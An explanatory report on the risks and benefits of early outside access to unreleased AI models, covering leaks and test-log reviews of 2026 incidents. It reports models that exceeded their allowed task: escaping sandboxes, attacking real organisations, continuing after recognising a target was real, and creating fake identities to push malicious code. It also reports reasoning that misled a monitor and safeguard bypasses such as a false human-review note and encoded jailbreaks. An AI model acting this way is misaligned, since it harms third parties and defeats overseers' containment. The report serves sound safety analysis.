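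There is at least one documented case of this kind of misuse. In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. It's unclear whether the bets concerned a model's release. Because the case involved an employee, it belongs, like the Mythos files, to the baseline of leaks that would happen without outside testers.

Outside testers could do the same, because an invitation to test a model suggests that its release may be near. They might also trade shares. For example, someone who learned early that a new model was very good at finding security flaws could bet on how security companies' shares would react. No case of an outside tester trading this way appears to be public, but such trading would be hard to detect, especially in markets that allow pseudonyms.

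A larger programme makes an investigation harder. If ten employees know a launch date, a suspicious bet leads to ten suspects. If 300 testers also know it, there are 310 suspects. The company also can't question the testers or inspect their work computers as easily as it can with its own staff.

Business advantage is more common and usually legitimate. A customer that tries a model before its competitors can plan products around it and learn what it does badly. One of the Sora artists valued this head start. The developer knows about the advantage and often offers it in place of payment. The recipient has not misused anything, though firms outside the programme may consider the advantage unfair.

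Recipients misuse confidential information when they use it for a purpose the developer did not agree to. For example, an evaluator could advise an investor on which developer is ahead, or a contractor could sell a competitor the questions a model fails on. These risks are plausible, but there is little public evidence about how often such misuse happens.

The Sora protesters complained of "art washing", but early access can also lead to favourable publicity without anyone asking for it. Testers who want to be invited to the next programme have a reason to praise the current model, or at least to keep their criticism private. Labenz's removal shows that testers can lose their access.

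The developer can also choose whom to quote. If 30 of 50 testers are disappointed and the developer publishes comments from five of the others, readers see only praise, even though every comment is honest. This makes launch-day testimonials weak evidence of a model's quality, but it doesn't show that any developer has traded access for praise.

### When the public benefits from a leak

How much a leak harms or helps depends on what it reveals. Whether a launch date stays secret matters mainly to the company and to traders, but keeping a safety problem secret can put other people in danger.

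| What leaks | Who could exploit it | Why the public might want to know |
|---|---|---|
| A model's existence and general abilities | Rivals planning launches, traders | Defenders and lawmakers can prepare |
| Its release date | Traders | Little reason |
| How the developer built it | Rivals | It may affect safety |
| A way around its safeguards | Attackers | Others can press for a repair, but details help attackers until then |
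| Ignored warnings about safety | Rivals and critics, to a limited extent | Outsiders can hold the company to account |

The Mythos files mainly revealed the model a few weeks early, since Anthropic announced it in April. A hospital that heard in March about a model with strong hacking abilities could start repairing old systems sooner. But the files did not show which flaws Mythos would find, and the hospital could not use the model to look for them. Rivals also gained only a few weeks' notice.

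A leak matters more if the company would never have published the information. According to the letter from the House Democrats, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move quickly so that models could ship on time, according to the letter, which cites The New York Times. The lawmakers say OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

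The lawmakers' account comes from critics of the company and relies partly on press reports. If it is accurate, OpenAI's official answer left out something that mattered to Congress, and the public learned it from the press. Such a disclosure is of little use to attackers, because a past warning about monitoring doesn't explain how to break into anything. It also doesn't help rivals train a model.

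A leaker may still be a poor judge of what to reveal. An employee who sees one worrying test may not know that colleagues have already fixed the problem, and an internal document can contain design secrets as well as a safety warning. Reporting to a board, a regulator or an independent evaluator is usually the better first step, because it lets someone examine the warning without informing competitors. This works only if the recipient is independent and willing to act. Labenz reached a board member, but says that person knew little about the model. Evaluators may also be unable to speak freely, because developers often control what they publish.

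More of these conversations are likely. Korbak and colleagues say that on 12 September Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. An evaluator who works alongside staff will hear about unfinished models, failed tests and design choices, often informally. The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations and not to use the dismissals as a reason to limit auditors' access.

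Strict enforcement could protect trade secrets but make the evaluations worse. An employee who isn't sure what is allowed may answer only the exact question an evaluator asks, and the evaluator may not know what else to ask. The three say their dismissal has already made former colleagues afraid to speak, but they are not neutral witnesses, and OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. A confidential survey of OpenAI's staff would be better evidence, particularly if it asked whether they had withheld relevant information from METR or other evaluators since October.

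## Reviews of test logs from models run without full safeguards

The break-in at Hugging Face, which METR investigated for OpenAI, was one of several cases in 2026 in which an AI model attacked real organisations during a test of its hacking ability. Companies found most of the others by searching their old test records. In each case the model did the damage itself while authorised people were testing it, and nobody had leaked it. The damage is still a harm of early access if it happened because outsiders were testing an unreleased model, so it matters who ran each test and whether the public could already use the model.

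### Why testers turn safeguards off

Testers, including the US government's CAISI, often use models with reduced safeguards, because a model may refuse a task it is able to do. Running a hacking test without the safety classifiers shows roughly what an attacker could do after getting around them, which helps the developer decide how strong the classifiers need to be.

Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises. Testers hide a piece of secret information, the flag, on a machine in a simulated network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The model may attack anything that looks like a way to the flag, so testers rely on a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), testing without the usual safeguards is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained.

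### What Anthropic found in 141,006 runs

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its records for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. It stopped all its hacking tests the same day and identified three incidents the next. All three involved environments from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Anthropic notified Irregular and contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July.

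The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. A run is one attempt by a model at one exercise. Six runs led to unauthorised access to real systems, or about 1 in 23,500. Four of the six were attempts at the same exercise and hit the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company it was supposed to attack, found a real one with the same name online and broke into it. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
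- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

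The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses against misuse of generally released models. They kept their safety training, unlike the helpful-only versions that some evaluators receive, but that training was evidently too weak a safeguard for this situation. Claude's task was to break into something, and its prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, so refusing to attack would have defeated the purpose of the test.

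Anthropic later found that the hacking classifiers on Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, would have blocked all three incidents. Separate classifiers that stop dangerous autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two of them. These results are the most direct evidence that the safeguard gap contributed to the harm. However, Anthropic ran the test itself on attacks it already knew about, and the classifiers might miss a different attack.

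The July search also missed an incident. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that turned out to have internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering records for METR. In one of them, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. This brought the total to four incidents in seven runs.

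Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

### The shared cause at Irregular

Irregular tests models for several leading developers. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an exercise in which a model had to help a malicious employee get into a company's database. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name and believed that no real organisation used it, but they missed a little-known website with a matching address. The instructions gave the model the correct addresses inside the simulated network, but in a few runs models used the environment's internet access to go to the real website instead.

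The companies' accounts of how that happened differ slightly. Anthropic attributes it to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the isolation controls had not been configured and that the firm corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) cites a source who told Axios that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures for exercises that typically had internet access.

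These accounts matter for deciding who was at fault. If the exercises normally used the internet, the mistake was telling the models they had no connection. Otherwise, it was failing to cut the exercises off from the internet. The written specification for each exercise could settle this, but neither side appears to have published any.

Irregular traces the problem to a single exercise. That fits the Opus 4.7 incident, but Anthropic said each of the three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario. All three had an open internet connection, but the unlucky company name explains only some of them. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) contrasts Irregular's statement that the incidents involved no sophisticated hacking with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 going to "extensive lengths" to publish its package.

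Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. They were hard to spot among the permitted attacks, which set off ordinary monitoring tools too, so useful monitoring has to account for what the exercise allows. Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours before a launch to run thousands of simulations, which leaves little time for people to read the logs.

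This supports the earlier argument that rushed preparations weaken security before release. But haste can't fully explain the failure, since Anthropic's incidents began as early as January and the firms had months to notice the open connection.

### Four companies, four announcements

Irregular notified all the relevant developers in late July, a spokesperson for the firm told Sabin, but the public learned about them one at a time.

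OpenAI heard from Irregular on 29 July and disclosed its incident on 4 August. OpenAI (2026) says a model exploited a basic flaw in a real website that shared a name with the fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data.

Meta followed on 5 August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving a model internet access. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports, citing an anonymous source, that it changed the other company's internal systems. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment, its monitoring and how it decides to authorise tests with reduced safeguards.

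On 7 August, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether any other clients were affected. On 18 September, 50 days after Anthropic's announcement, Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Google said it had contacted the affected companies but, in the statement Sabin quotes, did not say when.

The delay probably did little to stop other developers from checking their tests, because Anthropic had already described the cause in July. But it left the public with a wrong count for seven weeks. Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the delay also made one supplier's error look like a series of unrelated failures. Constantin argues that the episode is more about managing suppliers than about what the models can do.

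Constantin is right that the four announcements are not independent evidence. As with the contractor that serves many recipients in the simple leak model, one error exposed every developer that used Irregular. Irregular also says different models attacked the same website, so adding up the developers' counts of affected organisations could count one of them several times.

The open connection let the models reach real targets, but their behaviour also mattered. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model continued after recognising that its target was real, while Sabin reports that Gemini stopped once it recognised this.

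### The British test with internet access

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a similar incident during an exercise that began on 25 July. In this case, the institute deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had the developers' hacking classifiers switched off.

The exercise consisted of 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get harmful code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it, but that person refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that some actions had a limited effect outside the test.

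OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in a single run. About 21% of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and 3% of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs included an unauthorised action. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

Flaws in the exercise encouraged some of this misbehavior. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions made it look as if the model could succeed only by going beyond the permitted task. The institute also had not told the models how they could use the internet. But some models misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to succeed as intended.

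The overall rate, 10 runs in 122, is about 1,900 times Anthropic's 1 in 23,500. Most of the difference probably comes from differences in the tests and in what reviewers counted. All the British institute's runs had internet access, while Anthropic's total included any run that could have obtained it. The institute also counted failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted successful break-ins.

The institute detected the problem much faster than Anthropic did. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert. But the activity had begun three days earlier, and the alert came from general security monitoring. The institute had no system to monitor what the models did during the exercise.

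### Which models were unreleased

A model included in "pre-deployment testing" was not necessarily unreleased. Irregular usually tests the model that a developer is about to launch alongside at least one other for comparison, and a comparison model may already be on sale.

| Test | Model | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Irregular | Early version of Opus 4.6 | Unreleased |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | Opus 4.7 | Probably unreleased |
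| Anthropic, with Irregular | Mythos 5 | Not open to the public |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | Internal research model | Unreleased |
| OpenAI, with Irregular | Not named | Unknown |
| Meta, with Irregular | Muse Spark 1.1 | Probably unreleased |
| Google, with Irregular | Gemini, version not given | Probably unreleased |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos 5 | Limited release |
| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public |
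| OpenAI's own test (Hugging Face) | Internal research model | Unreleased |
| OpenAI's own test (Hugging Face) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Became public during the incident |

Anthropic says all four of its incidents occurred in evaluations that it regularly runs before release, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* adds that the company did not intend its research model for general release. Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners, so the public had no access to it regardless of when the test took place. It is less certain whether Opus 4.7 was still unreleased when tested, because Anthropic has not published the dates of those four runs and could have included the model for comparison.

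Constantin dates the Irregular incidents to May, and SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) says Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July, which suggests that Meta's model was unreleased at the time. But Anthropic's incidents did not all happen in May, so that date probably doesn't apply to every company. The exact model and date of each run would be enough to show whether OpenAI's and Google's models were also unreleased.

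The most informative case is GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to everyone on 9 July, more than two weeks before the British test. The institute tested it without the classifiers that the public version has, so the two unauthorised actions were a consequence of privileged access to a released model.

### OpenAI's own test

OpenAI ran the tests in the Hugging Face incident itself, so the incident helps to separate the effect of missing safeguards from the effect of outside testers. The company had switched off the classifiers to measure how well its models could hack. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research prototype it never intended to release, and some to GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes Sol as OpenAI's most powerful public model when the company disclosed the incident.

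The models were running in a sandbox meant to control their internet access. On 8 July, they got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software. They correctly guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of its production systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

OpenAI had several warnings before the models escaped. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to a hacking test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff found that models had taken control of the software service. Staff took the service offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July. The models escaped through a different flaw the next day. OpenAI did not detect the later activity until 19 July, after Hugging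 Face had found and contained the attack.

No outside evaluator, contractor or customer was involved in this failure, so refusing outsiders early access would not have prevented it. It was still at least as serious as the failures at Irregular. This suggests that much of the harm comes from running capable models without safeguards, whoever does the testing. OpenAI's finding that the protections on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe also supports this.

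This explanation also fits a case in which early access played no part, because anyone could already download the model's weights. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) reports on a test by a firm called Frontier, in which a network setting left GitHub reachable. Frontier's chief executive said the model lacked guardrails that would have stopped its behaviour.

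Still, outside testing may add risks. The four incidents Anthropic found in its search of 481 million transcripts all came from environments built by one partner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a check of recent internal tests also found badly configured sandboxes, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere. The misunderstanding with Irregular shows the danger of two organisations each assuming that the other has sealed the environment.

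These incidents don't establish that outside testing is generally worse. The Irregular incidents share a cause, so they count as little more than one observation, and OpenAI's internal failure is another. A proper comparison would require running the same model on similar exercises inside and outside the developer, and reporting the number of runs and incidents for each. No developer appears to have published such a comparison.

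### What the logs can and cannot show

A log review covers only the runs that someone searched. Anthropic's figure of 1 in 23,500 is reliable for those runs, but it depends heavily on what is counted. Counting the three incidents instead of the six runs gives 1 in 47,000. Dividing the later total of seven runs by 481 million transcripts gives about 1 in 69 million, which means very little because most of those transcripts had nothing to do with a hacking test on an open connection. The number of hacking runs that actually had such a connection would be a better basis for a rate, but Anthropic has not published it.

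Another developer also cannot use these figures to predict its own risk, because the incidents were concentrated in a few faulty environments, and four of the first six runs came from a single exercise. Rates might range from no incidents in a million runs for a developer with well-sealed sandboxes to several in a hundred for one with an open connection and an impossible task.

Searches can also miss events, as Anthropic's first one did. The wider search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but four is a small number. A search that catches each incident independently with a probability of 70% would still have a 24% chance of finding all four. Both searches also relied partly on Claude, so both could miss events that Claude tends to overlook.

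Reviewing more logs helps only if people can handle the results. Anthropic's initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude broke into real systems in seven of them. That is about one in 1.3 million, far too few for people to find by hand. Review at this scale therefore needs a second automated stage, whose mistakes can go unnoticed.

The searches are even weaker evidence about misuse by people, because reviewers were looking for models that had reached real systems from a test. An evaluator's private search for software flaws could look like assigned work, and the evaluator might run any resulting attack from another computer. Finding no misuse by evaluators in these reviews therefore doesn't guarantee that there was none.

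A model's written reasoning can also mislead the people and programs reading it. In July, Anthropic said Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation as too confident. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points within the original run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

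The research model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop, which had looked encouraging in July, may have been luck. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. That permission addresses the main uncertainty in OpenAI's dispute with its dismissed staff. However, checking for one harm of early access this way requires giving another outside organisation some of the developer's secrets.

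### The changes Anthropic announced

On 31 August, Anthropic announced changes to its own tests and its outside partners' tests. It had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones, but both had resumed by then. It admitted that months of security work had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It had previously monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

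A new classifier checks for models that try aggressively to escape a test environment or unexpectedly obtain internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes and paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks.

It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

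- The test environment should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation.
- Testers should first have the model try to escape, under close supervision, and fix any weakness it finds.
- They should confirm that the model can complete the exercise by permitted means.
- The instructions should say what the model may attack and forbid it to use the internet, instead of merely stating that it has no access.
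- A monitor that knows these limits should watch each run, alert a person and end the exercise if the model exceeds them.

The first practice would probably have prevented the Irregular incidents. It would have done less at OpenAI, where the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, although the preliminary escape test might have found it. Checking that the exercise is solvable addresses one of the problems in the British test. Monitoring is the most broadly useful practice because it doesn't depend on predicting how a model will escape, but it has to work during the run. Anthropic's experience with the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning is a reason to have monitors check network activity too.

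The practices also make some tests less realistic. Real attackers use the internet, and Irregular argues that certain exercises lose much of their value without it. Anthropic allows exceptions if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task. The British institute has decided to justify internet access case by case and to add monitoring during runs.

Anthropic is preparing separate practices for partners that use Mythos 5 for defence, because they also have the model without its hacking safeguards. Isolating the model will be harder for these partners, since they may need it to examine live systems. They will have to rely more on clear limits and on monitoring that can stop the model in time.

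## Tests of how much an unreleased model adds and what safeguards remove

Testers can study both the capability lead and the safeguard gap under controlled conditions. The best recent evidence on the capability lead is a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

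### A network with no planted way in

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through by itself. It deliberately left a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in the new one, Zero Energy. The new range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with many standard defensive practices in place. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months. Britain's AI minister said nobody had expected a model to solve the range until 2027, according to *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026).

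| Model | Status in mid-November | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public since July | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Public since September | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Unreleased when tested | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 runs suggest, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78%.

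AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. By then the public could already use GPT-6 Astra, which also solved the range, so the unreleased model's advantage on this test was that it took about 60% less time and money. By contrast, a leak of GPT-6 Astra in August would have given an attacker an ability that Sol, then OpenAI's most powerful public model, had not shown. However, AISI has not yet tested other developers' models on Zero Energy, so one of them might have narrowed GPT-6 Astra's lead.

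To interrupt GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, a developer would have had to cut off access within 5 hours and 18 minutes. OpenAI shut down the Sora protest page in about three hours, which would have been fast enough. In the 14 days that the Discord group apparently had Claude Mythos Preview, an intruder with GPT-6.2 Astra could have completed 21 runs of median length one after another, or many more in parallel.

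### What limits the result

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public could do with them. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders and responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started with a foothold inside the network. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start with a foothold.

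The error makes the Astra models' success less impressive. It affects the comparison with Sol less if Sol had the same head start, since Sol still failed. However, AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger text budget, or different prompts. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

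AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the models can do more than they showed. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. The results could understate the models' general ability and still overstate their chances against a company with an alert security team.

Irregular, the firm whose faulty test environments led to several real break-ins, found a much smaller lead on individual tasks in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's average success rate was 100% both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for Sol. At evading detection, Astra averaged 52% and Sol 51%. Zero Energy did not test evasion, the skill in which Astra had improved least, because it had nobody to evade.

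A small lead on single tasks can still become a large one in a long attack. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Without retries, a model that succeeds at each step 94% of the time would complete all 32 in 14% of runs, while one that succeeds 99% of the time would do so in 72%. Real models can retry, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they help explain how Sol could do well on Irregular's single tasks and fail every run on Zero Energy.

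Irregular also concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI's models did break into a hardened network, though the accidental foothold may explain some of the difference. Until AISI repeats the test from outside the network, it is safer to conclude that Astra has a large lead in moving through a well-defended network than that it has an equally large lead in getting into one.

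### How long a lead lasts

A rival's public model can end a capability lead within weeks. gentic.news, a technology news site, reports that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about level with Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and scored 71.4% on expert hacking exercises, while Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten and scored 68.6%. These differences are too small to rank the two models. Both came out in April 2026, so before the end of that month the public could use a model that nearly matched, on these tests, the one the Discord group had reached. But the public model had safeguards, so the group still had an advantage in any task those safeguards would block.

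Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without safeguards, remove more of the advantage. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models with older closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the longer ranges, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open-weight models were taking less time to catch up. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

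Estimates for general ability vary more:

- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.
- CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May, though AISI found it only five months behind on short hacking tasks.

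The choice of test explains some of this spread. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even unintentionally, so the longer estimate may be closer to the gap on an unfamiliar target.

A reasonable central estimate is that open-weight models take four to seven months to match a new frontier model at hacking. GPT-6 Astra was released on 3 September, so an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps in hacking ability that began in April 2026, so the wait could be longer.

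These lags are measured from public release, but a leak happens earlier. If a tester leaked a model's weights a month before release, the thief would have them for five to eight months before an equally good open-weight model appeared. If only access leaked, the developer could revoke it much sooner, so the lag is an upper limit on how long the stolen access stays valuable.

### How the value of one leak would fall

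Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the general score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. That was 64 days after Fable 5.1's release, which puts the release on 1 September. Suppose, for example, that an intruder had got into an unprotected version of Fable 5.1 on 1 August and nobody had noticed.

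| Period | What everyone else could use | What the intruder gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 31 August | Older, weaker models | A stronger model and no safeguards |
| 1 September to 3 November | Fable 5.1 with safeguards | Mainly the missing safeguards |
| From 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro, with weights that users can modify | Little, on this measure |

The stolen access would have lost most of its value within 95 days. An attacker interested only in hacking might have kept an advantage for longer, because the score covers general ability and open models are usually further behind in hacking. The intruder could also have kept anything the model found in August, such as a list of unpatched flaws.

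Attackers can already do a lot without a leaked model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. A fair estimate of a leak's harm has to subtract the harm the same attacker could have done with tools like GLM 5.3.

### What the safeguards would have blocked

AISI ran all three models without safeguards, so its test measures the capability lead but not the safeguard gap. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that gap could matter more than the lead. If the safeguards on the public GPT-6 Astra would have blocked every attempt on Zero Energy, a leak of the newer model without safeguards would have raised an attacker's success rate from zero to nearly 100%. If they would have blocked none, the leak would only have made the attack faster and cheaper. Testing the public version on the same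 range, with its safeguards on, would show how many attempts they block.

In a narrower test, OpenAI ran a set of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so nearly four fifths fewer got through with Astra. The test compares two different models, not one model before and after a fix, but it still gives an idea of what an intruder would have gained from an early Astra whose training against jailbreaks was no better than Sol's.

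Repeated tries reduce the difference between Sol and Astra. If each try had an independent chance of success at these rates, five tries would succeed at least once 93% of the time against Sol and 36% against Astra. After 20 tries, the figure for Astra would be 83%. Real tries are not independent. A developer may also close the account before one succeeds, so monitoring matters as well as refusals. An intruder with a version that has neither would not need to keep trying.

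OpenAI also retests Astra against jailbreaks that worked in earlier rounds of testing by its staff and outsiders. This reduces the chance that an old weakness will return, but a high score on known attacks is weaker evidence that the model will resist new ones.

### Faults that government testers found

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described what CAISI and AISI had found in their products, giving the most detailed public accounts of safeguards before and after repairs. CAISI, which had first studied ChatGPT Agent through early access, found two security flaws in the released version. It combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent and got past other protections, which OpenAI's engineers had at first thought made the flaws harmless. This worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user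 on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The flaws endangered the product's users, and few people used it before release, so leaked early access would have done little immediate harm. But someone who found the flaws through that access could have prepared an attack for launch day.

AISI worked with OpenAI to test safeguards meant to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. OpenAI gave AISI prototype safeguards and models that had not been trained to refuse, and let it test with some protections switched off. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. In response, OpenAI changed parts of the system, retrained classifiers and adjusted how it enforced its rules.

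At Anthropic, the two institutes attacked successive versions of the classifiers that protect Claude against similar misuse. They got past an early version by adding a false note that a person had already reviewed the content. They also built a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many harmful requests, by encoding the conversation in a way the classifiers did not recognise. Anthropic patched the first weakness but redesigned the safeguards in response to the second, because a patch for one encoding would not have stopped others.

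Until the developers fixed the weaknesses, an intruder with leaked access to the early versions could have used these methods, and leaked test reports would have saved the intruder the work of finding them. The two companies did not publish a date for every fix, so it is impossible to count how many weaknesses remained in the public version at release.

More recent tests have found a different kind of fault. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. Claude Mythos 5 had tried something similar on a real project in July, when AISI let models use the internet. The later simulations revealed the same kind of behaviour without touching any real system, so testers don't always have to risk a live test to find it. Their results became public in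 late September, after Astra's release.

OpenAI told The Guardian that it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards against risky cybersecurity help than the version AISI had tested, and with extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. Thesis9 dates the model's safety document to 17 November, four days after AISI's test ended. A leak of AISI's access on its first day would therefore have given about a week's use of a version less protected than the public one. The tighter safeguards may not have been a response to AISI's findings, since four days is a short time to design and check a change.

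### How much of this is a benefit of early access

Finding these faults is the best-measured benefit of giving outsiders early access. If testers report a universal jailbreak before release, the developer can fix it before millions of people could use it.

A count of faults overstates the benefit, however, because people would have found some of them anyway. Suppose a developer needs ten days to repair a jailbreak. If an evaluator finds it three weeks before release, the developer can repair it before the public has access. If a customer finds it on launch day and reports it at once, the vulnerable version is public for ten days. Early access therefore avoids ten days of exposure, or more if the first person to find the fault after release would have kept it secret. The flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent show that good testing after release also works, at least when the developer can repair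 a fault in a day.

Testing can be useful even when it doesn't lead to a repair. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model was Critical for cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI's test supports the rating for both Astra models and gives governments and companies evidence about the threat that doesn't come only from the developer.

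### Why no test measures the harm of a leak

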